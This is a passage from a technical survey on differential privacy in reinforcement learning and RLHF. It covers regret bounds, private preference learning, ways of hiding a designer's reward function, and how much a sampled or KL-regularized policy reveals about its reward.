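Reaching 3.1 bits takes at least four clean pass/fail rewards. Four are enough if each one can show, for example, whether the rewarded action is in a given set of eight. A system that can only try one action at a time needs 14 trials to reach 90%. With randomized response at ε = 1, a label carries at most 0.16 bits, so reaching 3.1 bits takes at least 20 labels. At ε = 0.1, it takes more than 1,700.

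The 10,000 labels at ε = 0.1 carry at most 18 bits in total, so they could support 90% success on no more than five unrelated choices of this kind. If pretraining has already narrowed each choice to two equally likely actions, 90% success takes only 0.53 bits per choice, and 18 bits could cover up to 33 choices.

A policy that succeeds 90% of the time cannot hide which action is rewarded, because it must contain at least 3.1 of the 4 bits that identify that action. The bound does not require the policy to reveal anything else about the designer, so two designers who would reward the same action for different reasons can remain indistinguishable.

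### Regret in private reinforcement learning

When a system learns by trial and error, theorists usually measure its regret, the total reward it loses over K episodes compared with the best policy. An episode is one complete run of the task, often with a new user. If regret grows more slowly than K, the average loss per episode shrinks toward zero.

Ordinary differential privacy does not suit this setting because it requires that replacing one user barely change any output, including the actions that user receives. A patient's treatment could then hardly depend on the patient's condition. He and Zhou (2026) note in *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* that this requirement forces regret to grow in proportion to K even when each user needs only one decision. Most work therefore uses joint differential privacy (joint DP), which applies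 the usual condition to all outputs except the actions shown to the replaced user. Under joint DP, the learner sees the raw data, so users must trust it. Local DP in this setting protects each user's states as well as the rewards.

*Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration itself is Joint Differentially Private* (Lu, Gajane and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results for tabular problems, where the learner can list every state and action. Garcelon and colleagues proved in 2021 that under local DP, privacy multiplies the regret for any algorithm. Qiao and Wang later obtained the best known upper bounds under both joint and local DP, and the part of their bounds unrelated to privacy matches the theoretical minimum.

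Modern systems have too many states to list, so they estimate the value of an action with a function such as a neural network. He and Zhou give the first regret bound for private online learning with general functions of this kind. Their algorithm keeps a set of candidate value functions, scores each by how well it fits past data and how much reward it predicts, and picks one with the exponential mechanism.

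Every update reuses all the earlier episodes and so consumes some of the privacy budget. The algorithm therefore changes its policy only once per batch. Larger batches mean fewer updates and less noise in each, but the policy stays out of date for longer. The best compromise gives a regret of order

√K + K^(3/5) / ε^(2/5),

leaving out logarithms, the length of an episode and the difficulty of exploration. With 100,000 episodes and ε = 1, the batches contain about 1,000 episodes each, and the two terms are about 316 and 1,000. The privacy term per episode depends only on the product Kε, so a tenfold cut in ε requires ten times as many episodes to keep this loss constant. Under local DP, the same cut requires about a hundred times as much data.

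The theorem assumes that the rewards in an episode add up to at most 1, that the candidate set contains the true optimal value function, and that the set is closed under the one-step update that defines such functions. He and Zhou drop the closure condition for tasks in which each action has a predictable effect and a single reward arrives at the end, as when a language model writes an answer and receives one score. The regret is still of order K^(3/5).

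Two earlier papers claimed regret of order √K for a simpler case, in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features, but He and Zhou found errors in the proofs. Those algorithms update the policy only when a matrix that summarizes past data has grown enough, which should happen about log K times. Privacy requires adding noise to that matrix, and the noisy version need not grow steadily, so the log K count no longer follows. For methods that do not build a model of the environment, the best established bound in this case is also K^(3/5). Model-based methods achieve √K for a related class of linear problems, because they can use a tree of partial sums to release the necessary statistics with little noise.

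In most of this work, the reward function belongs to the environment and is the same for every user, so joint DP protects each user's episode but does not protect the reward function. *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (He, 2026) considers users who each bring their own reward function, and its guarantee covers that function as well as the user's episode. The functions can differ arbitrarily between users and can depend on statistics the learner has already published.

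The resulting regret has a leading term of order K^(3/4), the same as for the non-private algorithm the method builds on. Privacy adds terms of order K^(5/8) and K^(1/2). For K = 100 million episodes, these powers are 1,000,000, 100,000 and 10,000. The privacy terms look small partly because the non-private algorithm learns slowly. Other non-private methods achieve regret of order √K when rewards and transitions depend on the same features, and a privacy term of order K^(5/8) would dominate that.

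This result also depends on strong assumptions about the reward. Each reward function must be linear in known features, with coefficients of limited size, and the learner sees the whole function after the episode, including the rewards of actions nobody took. Without the linear form, the learner would have to add noise to every entry in a table of rewards, in proportion to the square root of the number of entries. For a robot with four moves on a 10 × 10 grid, the table has 400 entries, so each would need 20 times the noise that a single entry would need on its own.

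Lu and colleagues examine an algorithm that already contains noise for another purpose. Randomized least squares value iteration (RLSVI) estimates the value of every action, adds Gaussian noise to the estimates, and takes the action that then looks best. The noise encourages exploration, and it shrinks as the algorithm gains experience with an action. They prove that this noise alone provides joint DP, so the regret bounds for RLSVI hold with no extra cost for privacy. For S states, A actions, K episodes of H steps and

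x = 2AK / (H² ln(2HSA)),

the budget is ε = x + 2√(x ln(1/δ)).

The budget therefore grows with the number of episodes. The table gives its value for 100 states, four actions, 20 steps per episode and δ = 10⁻⁶.

| Episodes (K) | Budget (ε) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 12.7 |
| 10,000 | 54 |
| 100,000 | 313 |

In this example, ε stays below 1 for only eight episodes. After 1,000 episodes, the guarantee allows the probability of an outcome to differ between two users by a factor of over 300,000, which is hardly a restriction. These are upper limits, so the real leakage may be smaller. The theorem also applies only to pairs of users who pass through the same states and actions but differ in their rewards, which Lu and colleagues call a strong assumption. In a medical application, the theorem would protect the outcome of a treatment but not the patient's condition.

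### Rates for learning from private preferences

The theorems on private preference learning all assume that people choose by the Bradley-Terry model and that the reward behind their choices is bounded. They differ in what they protect and in what form the reward can take. In the table, "error" is the distance between the estimated and true parameters of the reward, and "gap" is how far the trained policy falls short of the best one. The rates omit constants and logarithms, and c = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1).

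| Source | Protection | Assumed reward | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Label, local DP | Linear in d known features | Privacy adds an error of √(d/n)/(e^ε − 1) |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Label, central DP | Linear in d known features | Privacy adds an error of 1/(εn), times a power of d |
| Cho and Sun | Prompt, responses and label, central DP | Linear in d known features | Gap of d/n + d/(n²ε²) |
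| *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* | Label, local DP | Any function in a known class, with values from 0 to B | Gap of 1/((e^ε − 1)²n) |
| Weng and colleagues | Label, local DP, with a fraction α of labels corrupt | Any function with values from 0 to a fixed maximum | Gap of c/√n + α or c/√n + cα |

The first two rows show how much less error privacy adds when there is a trusted party. With n = 10,000 comparisons and ε = 0.1, and ignoring the number of features, the error without privacy is of order 1/√n = 0.01. Local DP multiplies this error by about 20, while central DP only adds a term of order 1/(εn) = 0.001.

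Chowdhury and colleagues also prove lower bounds, which show that no local method can improve on the dependence on n, d and ε. The constants depend heavily on the size of the rewards. When one response scores far above another, people choose it almost every time, so their choices reveal little about how large the difference is. The upper bounds therefore include a factor of about 10 if the largest possible score has size 1, and about 400 if it has size 3.

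Chowdhury and colleagues obtained their estimator by replacing the usual training loss with one that corrects for the random flips. Under the corrected loss, the average gradient points in the same direction as it would with clean labels but is only 1 − 2q times as long, or 0.46 times at ε = 1. Their analysis of ordinary maximum likelihood had worked only for fairly weak privacy. Weng and colleagues have since shown that maximum likelihood is near-optimal at every privacy level if the likelihood accounts for the flips, so the corrected loss is unnecessary.

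Cho and Sun's gap is the sum of the ordinary statistical term, d/n, and a privacy term equal to d/n divided by nε². At ε = 0.1, the two terms are equal at about 100 comparisons, and at 10,000 comparisons the privacy term is 1% of the statistical term.

The formula makes the bound look somewhat better than it is, because it treats λ, which measures how much the features vary in the direction where they vary least, as a constant. Feature vectors of limited length cannot keep varying by a fixed amount in all d directions as d grows, so λ must shrink at least as fast as 1/d. The hidden constants can therefore grow with the number of features.

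Cho and Sun prove a lower bound for every (ε, δ)-private algorithm for linear rewards. The proof compares two reward functions that differ only on one rare kind of prompt. If only a few records concern that kind of prompt, group privacy limits how much they can affect the output. At ε = 0.1, a preference that appears in only two or three comparisons has almost no effect on the policy, however clear it is. Differential privacy thus tends to hide the rare exceptions in a designer's objective while the policy learns its main features. This is a serious drawback for a designer who cares about rare but dangerous cases.

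In their simulations with seven features and ε = 1, a private reward model did better than DPO with private gradients when there were 1,000 comparisons and a strong KL penalty (a gap of 0.024 against 0.270). It did worse with 100 comparisons and a weak penalty (0.323 against 0.176), since a weak penalty lets errors in the reward model affect the policy more. The private reward model also did better in their experiment with a language model.

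*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* allows nonlinear rewards. Local noise reduces the effective sample size by the same factor as before, so training at ε = 0.1 needs 400 times as many labels. The gap falls as 1/n, while earlier bounds without a KL penalty fall as 1/√n. With the penalty, the objective curves smoothly around its maximum, so a small error in the estimated reward lowers the objective by only about the square of that error. A matching lower bound shows that the 1/n rate is the best possible once n is large.

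This theorem applies to real training only if the dataset includes enough responses of the kind the best policy would give, since the learner cannot collect new ones. The bound also contains a factor of e^B, where B is the range of the reward. The paper's experiments clip the reward between −5 and 5, so B is 10 and e^B is about 22,000. The theorem thus predicts how the amount of data needed changes with ε, but not how many labels a particular run requires.

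A second algorithm in the paper collects comparisons as it learns and deliberately tries responses whose reward is uncertain. It does not depend on the coverage of a fixed dataset, and its regret over T rounds is of order log T/(e^ε − 1)². The algorithm often takes too much computation to run when the class of reward functions is large, and the experiments cover only the offline version.

Real labels also contain mistakes and sometimes deliberate manipulation. Weng and colleagues assume that a fraction α of the labels come from an arbitrary source, and they find that the damage depends on whether this happens before or after randomized response. Suppose people are evenly split between A and B, ε = 0.1, and someone replaces 1% of the labels with votes for A. If the replacement comes before randomized response, the noise shrinks the false lead and the learner's correction for the noise restores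 it to its original size, so the learner estimates a split of 50.5 to 49.5. If the replacement comes afterwards, the noise doesn't shrink the false lead but the correction still magnifies it 20 times, so the learner estimates a split of 60 to 40.

More data reduces the c/√n term in their bound but not the terms that contain α. Earlier bounds had √α in place of α, and √(cα) in place of cα, so they overstated the harm from rare corruption. Results on the simpler problem of estimating an average show that the new terms cannot be improved. Strong local noise therefore makes it easier for anyone who can alter the labels after randomization to manipulate training. A developer who relies on this noise has to secure the stored labels as well as the original answers.

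## Guarantees for the designer's objective rather than for single judgements

A designer who likes brevity might collect 10,000 comparisons, each between a short answer and a long one. The annotators follow the designer's instructions and pick the short answer 62% of the time. Randomized response at ε = 1 reverses about 2,700 of their labels, which lowers the reported share to about 55.5%. Anyone who knows the flip probability can correct for it and recover the 62%, give or take one percentage point. The noise gives each annotator the promised protection but doesn't hide the designer's preference for brevity.

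Differential privacy is designed to let such patterns be learned, as with the link between smoking and lung cancer. To protect the objective, a designer has to change what the definition compares. Some researchers compare whole reward functions, while others compare the possible values of a property of the dataset, such as the 62%.

### Functional noise in Q-learning

In Q-learning, the system estimates for each state s and action a a value Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect if it takes a in s and acts well afterwards. It takes the action with the highest value. These values reveal a good deal about the rewards, which Wang and Hegde (2019) try to reduce in *Privacy-preserving Q-Learning with Functional Noise in Continuous Spaces*. They call two reward functions neighbours if the rewards differ by at most 1 at every state and action. All the rewards may change at once, so the whole function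 is in effect one record.

Wang and Hegde analyze states that are numbers between 0 and 1, such as positions on a track. There are infinitely many such states, and existing methods needed more noise the more states an observer could query. For each action, Wang and Hegde instead draw a random function from a Gaussian process, and this function assigns noise to every state. The noise is similar at nearby states and nearly independent at distant ones.

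1. When the system reaches a state, the algorithm draws the noise g(s, a) for that state, consistent with the values it has already drawn for nearby states.
2. The system takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + g(s, a), receives a reward r and moves to a new state s′.
3. The algorithm computes a target, r + γ · max[Q(s′, a′) + g(s′, a′)], where the maximum is over the next action a′ and the discount γ makes later rewards count for less.
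4. After a batch of B steps, it adjusts the neural network that computes Q by one small gradient step, to bring Q(s, a) + g(s, a) closer to the targets.
5. It discards the old noise, starts a new random function and repeats the process. (The algorithm can also keep the same noise for several batches, but Wang and Hegde recommend a reset every time.)

The privacy proof relies on each step being small. If two reward functions are neighbours, one update from the same starting point produces two value functions whose difference is at most proportional to the learning rate divided by B. Adding random functions of the right size masks that difference. Because every update uses some of the privacy budget, the noise has to grow with the square root of the number of updates and in inverse proportion to ε. A hundred times as many updates need ten times the noise. The bound on each step assumes that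 the noise stays below a certain size, and the small chance that it doesn't adds to δ.

DP-SGD does not fit this setting well. Its usual noise calculation assumes that only one record in a batch can change, but a different reward function can change all B rewards in the batch, so the noise must be B times as large. In Wang and Hegde's experiment, which covers only one small problem, agents trained at ε = 0.45 learned with functional noise but did not improve with DP-SGD or with noise added to the rewards.

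The guarantee requires that the rewards affect the policy only through the noisy values. Many policy-gradient methods, including those common in RLHF, compute their updates from the rewards directly. Wang and Hegde say that the policy would then need its own noise.

How much the guarantee hides also depends on the scale of the rewards. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, any two objectives are neighbours and the guarantee covers the whole objective. If they range from 0 to 100, two objectives can be 100 steps apart. Group privacy then allows the probability of an outcome to differ by a factor of up to e^(100ε), so the guarantee hides only small differences between objectives.

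### A reward table with noise added once

A designer who already knows the rewards and the environment can plan a policy without trial and error. In this setting, Benvenuti, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Functions in Policy Synthesis for Markov Decision Processes*, write the rewards as a table with an entry for each state and action, add Gaussian noise to every entry once, and compute the best policy for the noisy table. By the post-processing rule, the policy and any behaviour it produces have the same privacy guarantee as the noisy table.

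Their neighbours are tables that differ in one entry by at most b. The noise needs a standard deviation of

σ = (b/2ε) · (z + √(z² + 2ε)),

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ. For b = 1, ε = 1.3 and δ = 0.01, z is 2.33 and

σ = (2.33 + √(5.41 + 2.6)) / 2.6 ≈ 2.

On a grid of 100 squares where the goal is worth 10 and every other square is worth 0, the goal's noisy value beats that of any particular other square 99.98% of the time, and it is the highest on the grid at least 98% of the time. The noise hides whether the goal was worth 10 or 9, but the planner can still find the goal, and so can anyone who sees the noisy table or watches where the robot goes.

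This helps to explain why the paper found an average loss of only 5% of the total reward at ε = 1.3. The test used two agents on a 4 × 4 grid. Each agent earned 5 if it stayed put while both were in one corner and −1 for anything else, so the goal leads every other entry by 6. At ε = 1.3, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.3 if b = 1 and δ = 0.1, or 2.6 if b = 2. Benvenuti and colleagues calculate that the goal keeps the highest reward with a probability of at most 63% at ε = 0.1 and 99.6% at ε = 1. These figures match b = 1 and δ = 0.1, although the paper sets b at 2 for this test.

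At ε = 0.1, where the noise often hides the goal, the loss was 108%. A loss can exceed 100% because the total reward can turn negative. Raising the goal's reward from 5 to 50 cut the loss at the same ε to 1.5%. Benvenuti and colleagues recommend such gaps between the goal's reward and the others to designers who want the goal to remain distinguishable despite the noise. In these tests, privacy caused little loss when the goal's location was still easy to identify.

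With several agents, the amount of noise needed also depends on who adds it. Each agent can add noise to its own table, or a central party can add noise to the joint table. One entry in an agent's table affects many entries in the joint table, one for each combination of the other agents' actions, so the central party has to add much more noise. For ten agents at ε = 1, the standard deviation of the noise is 2.5 if each agent adds its own and about 66,000 if the central party adds it. This reverses the usual pattern, in which a trusted party needs less noise.

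In another simulation, a vehicle chose its route from a 20 × 20 set of waypoints while an observer tried to predict its destination from its motion. Without noise, the observer succeeded when the vehicle was still 101.5 km away. With noise at ε = 0.2, the vehicle got 54 km closer before the observer succeeded. Noise can only delay the prediction, because the observer learns the destination once the vehicle arrives.

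Because neighbouring tables differ in only one entry, the method offers little protection for an objective that spans the table, such as the earlier example with a reward of 1 on the 5,000 northern squares and 0 on the 5,000 southern ones. To hide which half earns the reward, the designer could calibrate the noise to a change in all 10,000 entries, which multiplies σ by √10,000 = 100, from 2 to 200. An observer who compares the averages of the two halves would then identify the rewarded half correctly only about 60% of the time. The planner would do even worse, because it looks for individual squares with high noisy values, and the highest value on the grid would be in the rewarded half barely more than 50% of the time.

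### The objection to measuring distance between rewards

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) argue in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* that numerical closeness is the wrong measure for reward functions, because an observer mainly wants to know how the designer ranks policies, and two close reward functions may rank them all in the same order. In the example with the goal worth 10, every reward function within 1 of the true one gives the goal at least 9 and every other square at most 1, so an observer who cannot tell these functions apart still knows where the goal is.

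The distance between two reward functions can also overstate how much they differ in effect. If the designer doubles every reward, the new function may be far from the old one, but it ranks the policies identically.

The best reply is that the neighbourhood in this example is too small. Two reward functions that put the same goal on different squares are 10 apart. If the definition counts all functions up to 10 apart as neighbours, the guarantee limits what anyone can learn about the goal's location, whatever inference method they use and even if they know exactly how the designer added the noise.

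Such a guarantee severely limits how well the policy can find the goal, though. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be on any of 100 squares, and the training procedure satisfies pure differential privacy at ε = 1.3 over the wider neighbourhood. If the policy heads for the right square with probability p, wherever the goal is, it must head for each of the 99 wrong squares with probability at least p/e^1.3, or p/3.67. These probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so p is at most 3.6%, compared with 1% for a blind guess.

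The reply therefore defends the definition but doesn't make it useful for this purpose. A norm can protect the ranking of policies if the neighbourhood is wide enough to include reward functions that rank them differently, but a policy trained under that guarantee can't follow the ranking well. Noise calibrated to a norm also hides differences that don't matter to anyone, such as the overall scale of the rewards.

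Chirra and colleagues propose deception instead. Their agent deliberately takes misleading routes while keeping its expected reward above a minimum that the user sets. Functional noise guarantees no such minimum. In their tests, functional noise hid the rewards nearly as well as the better of the method's two versions and better than the other. Two observers who knew about the deception also failed to recover the rewards well, but Chirra and colleagues don't prove a limit on what a cleverer observer could learn, whereas differential privacy provides one.

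### Attribute privacy and distribution privacy

Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2021), in *Attribute Privacy*, start from the fact that the owner wants to hide. They build on a general framework called Pufferfish, in which the owner lists possible secrets, the pairs of secrets that must look alike, and the probability distributions that could have produced the data. For each pair s₁ and s₂ and each distribution θ, the procedure M must satisfy

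Pr[M(X) ∈ T | s₁, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X) ∈ T | s₂, θ] + δ

for every set T of outputs. The inequality is the one from ordinary differential privacy, but it compares two values of the secret instead of two datasets that differ in one record.

Attribute privacy has two versions. Dataset attribute privacy protects a property of the records themselves. A hospital might use it to hide what fraction of its patients have a disease, even if the prevalence in the population is public. Distributional attribute privacy protects a parameter of the process that generates the records, such as the demographics of the people a company targets, which could reveal its marketing strategy.

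To publish a statistic with dataset attribute privacy, the owner adds Gaussian noise with variance

2 ln(1.25/δ) · (Δ/ε)² − V.

Δ is the largest change in the expected statistic between two values of the secret, and V is the statistic's variance when the secret is fixed. Suppose the hospital publishes the average length of stay, which is expected to be 0.1 days longer at one prevalence of the disease than at another. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the total standard deviation must be at least 0.31 days. If chance variation between patients already gives the average a standard deviation of 0.2 days, the hospital needs to add noise with a standard deviation of only 0.24 days. If chance variation alone gives more than 0.31 days, the hospital can publish the exact average.

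The saving depends on what the observer knows. An observer who has seen the patients' records faces no chance variation, so V gives no protection against them, whereas ordinary differential privacy holds even if the observer knows every record but one. The basic theorem also requires the statistic to be normally distributed given the secret. Zhang and colleagues extend it to approximately normal statistics, with a weaker guarantee.

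*Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (Chen and Ohrimenko, 2023) uses a simpler definition. The data owner lists pairs of distributions for the entire dataset, and each output must be about equally likely under both distributions in a pair. A government that wants to publish census statistics but hide the proportion of low earners would describe the data it expects at each proportion, then pair the proportions that must be hard to tell apart.

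The amount of noise depends on the farthest that any probability has to move to turn one distribution of the statistic into the other. In Chen and Ohrimenko's example, a statistic can be 1, 2, 3 or 100. Its probabilities are 0.6, 0.2, 0 and 0.2 under one distribution and 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 under the other. Some of the probability at 100 has to move to 3, a distance of 97, so the basic method adds Laplace noise with a scale of 97/ε. Everything else moves by at most 1, so the scale falls to 1/ε if the owner accepts δ = 0.1, which is far too high for most purposes.

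Chen and Ohrimenko tested their methods on real datasets against an attack that tries to infer global properties. The noise made the attack less effective, and the published statistics were much more useful than under group privacy.

### Quantizing a statistic

Both of these definitions rely on added noise. *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows that rounding can work better when the owner wants to release a whole dataset but hide one statistic, such as the mean. Adding zero-mean noise to every record leaves the mean visible because the noise cancels out, so the paper's method changes the mean itself.

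The privacy measure is the probability that the best possible attacker guesses the secret to within a tolerance t. The drawback is distortion, the worst-case average distance that the data must move to turn the original distribution into the released one. For a secret mean, the method has three steps.

1. Divide the range of possible means into bins of width s.
2. Find the bin that contains the true mean.
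3. Shift every record by the same amount, so that the mean of the released data lies at the midpoint of the bin.

The released data reveal only which bin the mean was in. If all means in the range are equally likely beforehand, the attacker succeeds with probability at most 2t/s, and the distortion is s/2. With bins of width s = 20 and a tolerance of t = 2, the probability is at most 20% and the distortion is 10.

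No other method can do much better. To hold every attacker to a 20% chance of success, the release must be compatible with a range of means too wide for four guesses to cover. Each guess covers an interval of width 4, so the range must be wider than 16. At least one mean in that range is more than 8 from the released mean, so the distortion must exceed 8. In general, rounding causes less than twice the minimum possible distortion.

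Like the rounding of rewards, this method is deterministic, so it provides no differential privacy. Its guarantee is an average over the means that were possible beforehand, so it is weaker against an attacker who already has a good idea of the answer.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. In daily page views for 117,277 Wikipedia pages, the secret was the mean, and in broadband traffic, it was the level that 95% of customers stay below. The attacker guessed that the secret was equal to the same statistic in the released data. For a given distortion, the attacker's error was generally larger with rounding than with noise-based methods from differential, attribute or distribution privacy. A few runs with differential privacy did better on the broadband data because of lucky noise. Lin and colleagues caution that the comparison cannot be entirely fair, because the noise-based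 methods are designed to provide different guarantees.

Repeated releases can weaken the protection. If one release places the mean between 40 and 60 and another, with different bins, places it between 50 and 70, an observer who sees both knows that it lies between 50 and 60. Lin and colleagues have no general rule for how fast the protection declines with each release, and they analyse only one secret at a time.

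*QuanText* (Wang, Lin and Fanti, 2026) adapts the idea to text and uses a different measure of privacy that does cover repeated releases. The secret is a proportion, such as the share of tweets that support a political position. That share may be correlated with topic or sentiment, so changing it alone isn't enough. The method instead starts from a list of γ possible mixes of these attributes, finds the k closest to the true mix, and picks one of them at random. A language model then rewrites the texts to match.

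With one attribute, the attacker's chance of naming the exact proportion rises by a factor of at most γ/k. This assumes that the language model rewrites perfectly and that writing style is unrelated to content. The bound weakens quickly as the number of attributes grows. For the tweets, which have five topics and a separate mix of positions and sentiments within each, the exponent on γ/k is 11. Even with γ/k = 2, the bound allows a 2,048-fold rise in the attacker's chance.

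The measured results are much better than this bound. When Wang and colleagues lowered γ/k from 12 to 2, the error of an attacker who labelled the released texts and counted them grew from about 1 percentage point to 10, while an overall score for the texts' usefulness fell from 0.85 to 0.77. Two ways of generating text under ordinary differential privacy left the attacker's error low at every budget from ε = 1 to ε = 4. That agrees with theory, but the only attack tested was a simple one that takes the released texts at face value.

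### What an application to rewards would have to specify

These researchers developed their definitions for data such as hospital records, census tables, web traffic and tweets. To apply one of these definitions to rewards, a designer would have to make several choices. The table illustrates these choices for the comparisons between short and long answers.

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| The secret | The share of comparisons that favour the short answer |
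| The values that must look alike | Any share from 50% to 70% |
| The model of the data | How annotators would label under each objective, and what an observer already expects |
| The release to protect | The labels, once, or every later version as well |
| What training must preserve | The preference for correct answers |

The model of the data is probably the hardest to supply. If the observer is the trained system, its pretraining text may already suggest how much people value brevity, and a guarantee that assumes all shares are equally likely would overstate the protection. As in the tweets, correlations also matter. If annotators who like short answers also tend to dislike bullet points, the labels on bullet points reveal the secret.

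With the choices in the table, the designer could round the share from 62% to 60% by changing 200 of the 10,000 labels. The worst case within the band would require changing 1,000 labels. If correlations add no information and all shares in the band are equally likely, an observer has at most a 20% chance of guessing the true share to within two points. Randomized response reversed 2,700 labels, but an observer could still estimate the share to within about one point.

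The policy would still learn to prefer short answers, and an observer would still learn that the designer prefers them. To hide the direction of the preference as well, the band would have to extend to both sides of 50%. A band from 30% to 70% has its midpoint at 50%, and labels split evenly between short and long answers would give the policy no reason to favour either. Rounding can therefore hide how strong a preference is, but not its direction if the policy needs to follow it.

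## Randomness in the policy's own choices

A language model usually samples its responses, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Someone who sees a single answer can't tell whether it had the highest reward or came up by chance. Developers who train with a KL penalty don't need to add this randomness separately, because the optimal policy under the penalty is random.

### Sampling as a privacy mechanism

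Under a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). The exponential mechanism picks option a with a probability proportional to

exp(ε · u(a) / 2Δ),

where u(a) is the option's score and Δ is the most that one record can change any score. If the reference policy is uniform, the two formulas coincide, with the reward as the score and ε = 2Δ/β. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* proves that the same ε holds for any reference policy that doesn't depend on the private data.

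The proof compares the probability of one response under two neighbouring datasets. Changing one record multiplies exp(r/β) by at most e^(Δ/β). The normalizing sum can shift by the same factor in the opposite direction, so the probability changes by a factor of at most e^(2Δ/β). This gives ε = 2Δ/β, so doubling β halves ε.

The size of Δ depends on how well the dataset covers the possible responses. In the simplest case, the learner has past trials of a few actions with rewards between 0 and 1, and it scores each action by its average reward. One record moves an average of N trials by roughly 1/N, so the least-tried action determines the guarantee. The learner in the paper also subtracts a "pessimism" penalty of w/√N, to avoid actions with little evidence behind them. If N is the number of trials of the least-tried action, the budget is

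ε = (1/β) · [4/(N − 1) + w/(N − 1)^(3/2)].

With β = 0.5 and w = 1, ε is 0.08 if the least-tried action has 101 trials and 10 if it has two.

For RLHF, the paper assumes that the reward is linear in d known features, with a coefficient vector of length at most B, and that the n comparisons vary enough in every direction of the feature space. One response to a fixed prompt then satisfies label DP with

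ε = (2 + 2e^(2B)) · kd/(nβ),

where k is larger when the data cover the features less evenly. With 100 features, 100,000 comparisons, B = 1, k = 1 and β = 0.5, ε is 0.034. It rises to 0.34 if β falls to 0.05, or to 1.6 if B rises to 3. The pessimism penalty does not affect this budget because it depends only on the prompts and responses, which label DP treats as public.

The paper also gives (ε, δ) versions for datasets that cover some actions poorly. The pessimism penalty is meant to make the policy unlikely to choose those actions, so that δ can account for them. In the version for simple actions, the paper claims this works for any coverage, but its formula for δ omits cases where a high average reward outweighs the penalty. Suppose the data contain 10,000 trials of one action, all with reward 0, and a single trial of another, with reward 1. With a uniform reference policy, β = 0.01 and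 w = 0.9, the policy almost always picks the second action. One more trial of that action, with reward 0, makes the policy almost always pick the first. The formula gives δ = 0.15 at ε ≈ 1, but a change this large requires a δ close to 1, so the claim fails without some condition on coverage.

Each of these guarantees covers a single sampled response. For T responses, the budgets add up to Tε. At ε = 0.034, the total is about 1 for 30 responses and 34 for 1,000. A tighter composition rule lowers the 34 to about 6.7 at δ = 10⁻⁶, but a deployed model can answer millions of prompts. Methods that make the policy itself private avoid this problem. For example, the method in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* randomizes the labels before training, so its guarantee covers any number of responses. The paper on KL regularization describes its own guarantee as weaker,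 in exchange for leaving the training algorithm unchanged.

The guarantee also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. If the log-probability of any response can be off by up to e, ε grows by 2e. In a 500-token response, errors of 0.01 per token can total 5, which would add 10 to ε.

### Reading the reward from the probabilities

An observer who can compute the policy's probabilities does not need to sample responses to learn about the reward. By the formula behind DPO, β · log(π/π₀) equals the reward up to one constant for each prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), which introduced DPO, shows that this constant does not affect the optimal policy.

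Suppose three responses to one prompt are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and a reference policy gives each a probability of one third.

| Response | Reward | Probability at β = 0.5 | β · log(π/π₀) | Probability at β = 5 | β · log(π/π₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 66.5% | 0.35 | 36.7% | 0.48 |
| B | 0.5 | 24.5% | −0.15 | 33.2% | −0.02 |
| C | 0 | 9.0% | −0.65 | 30.1% | −0.52 |

At β = 5 the policy looks almost uniform, but the recovered values are still 0.5 apart, as they are at β = 0.5. A larger β shrinks the log-ratios, and multiplying by β in the formula cancels this. Even probabilities rounded to whole percentages (37, 33 and 30) give gaps of 0.57 and 0.48. An observer who doesn't know β still learns the ranking and the relative size of the gaps.

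A larger β does help against someone who sees only a few responses. The expected lead of A over C reaches two standard errors after about five samples at β = 0.5 and about 600 at β = 5. If all six orderings of the three rewards are equally likely beforehand, the observer starts with 2.6 bits of uncertainty, and one response reveals 0.38 bits at β = 0.5 and 0.005 bits at β = 5. However, the policy at β = 5 reveals less mainly because it hardly optimizes the reward. It earns 0.53 on average, compared with 0.79 at β = 0.5 and 0.5 for choosing at random.

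In tasks with several steps, the probabilities determine less of the reward, because the choice of an action also reflects what the system expects to earn later. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much remains hidden when training rewards randomness with an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. Let λ be the weight of the bonus, γ the discount on later rewards, and v(s) any guess at the total value of being in state s. Exactly one reward function fits both the policy and the guess:

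f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · (average of v over the next state).

For a robot with four moves on a 10 × 10 grid, the reward function has 400 entries. The policy supplies 300 independent numbers, and the 100 values of v are free. Setting them all to zero leaves λ log π, so the scaled log-policy is one reward that explains the behaviour. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) also uses this fact. Cao and colleagues show that an observer can determine the reward up to a single constant by watching the system pursue it under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. The observer doesn't need the weights, because counting how often the system takes each action in each state eventually gives the policy's probabilities.

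A deterministic policy can reveal much less about the reward than a random one. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1 and the other gives one of 16 equally likely rewards, all below 1. The best policy always takes the first action and reveals nothing about the second action's reward. A policy that chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(r/β) takes the second action at a rate that identifies its reward exactly, which reveals all 4 bits. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove that this difference can be arbitrarily large. They study robots that infer people's goals, where the extra information is an advantage. They also found that the observer needs a reasonably accurate model of how the choices deviate from the optimum. In their simulations, an observer who wrongly assumed that choices followed the exp(r/β) rule could do worse than one who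 made no inference at all.

### Maximum entropy with a floor on the reward

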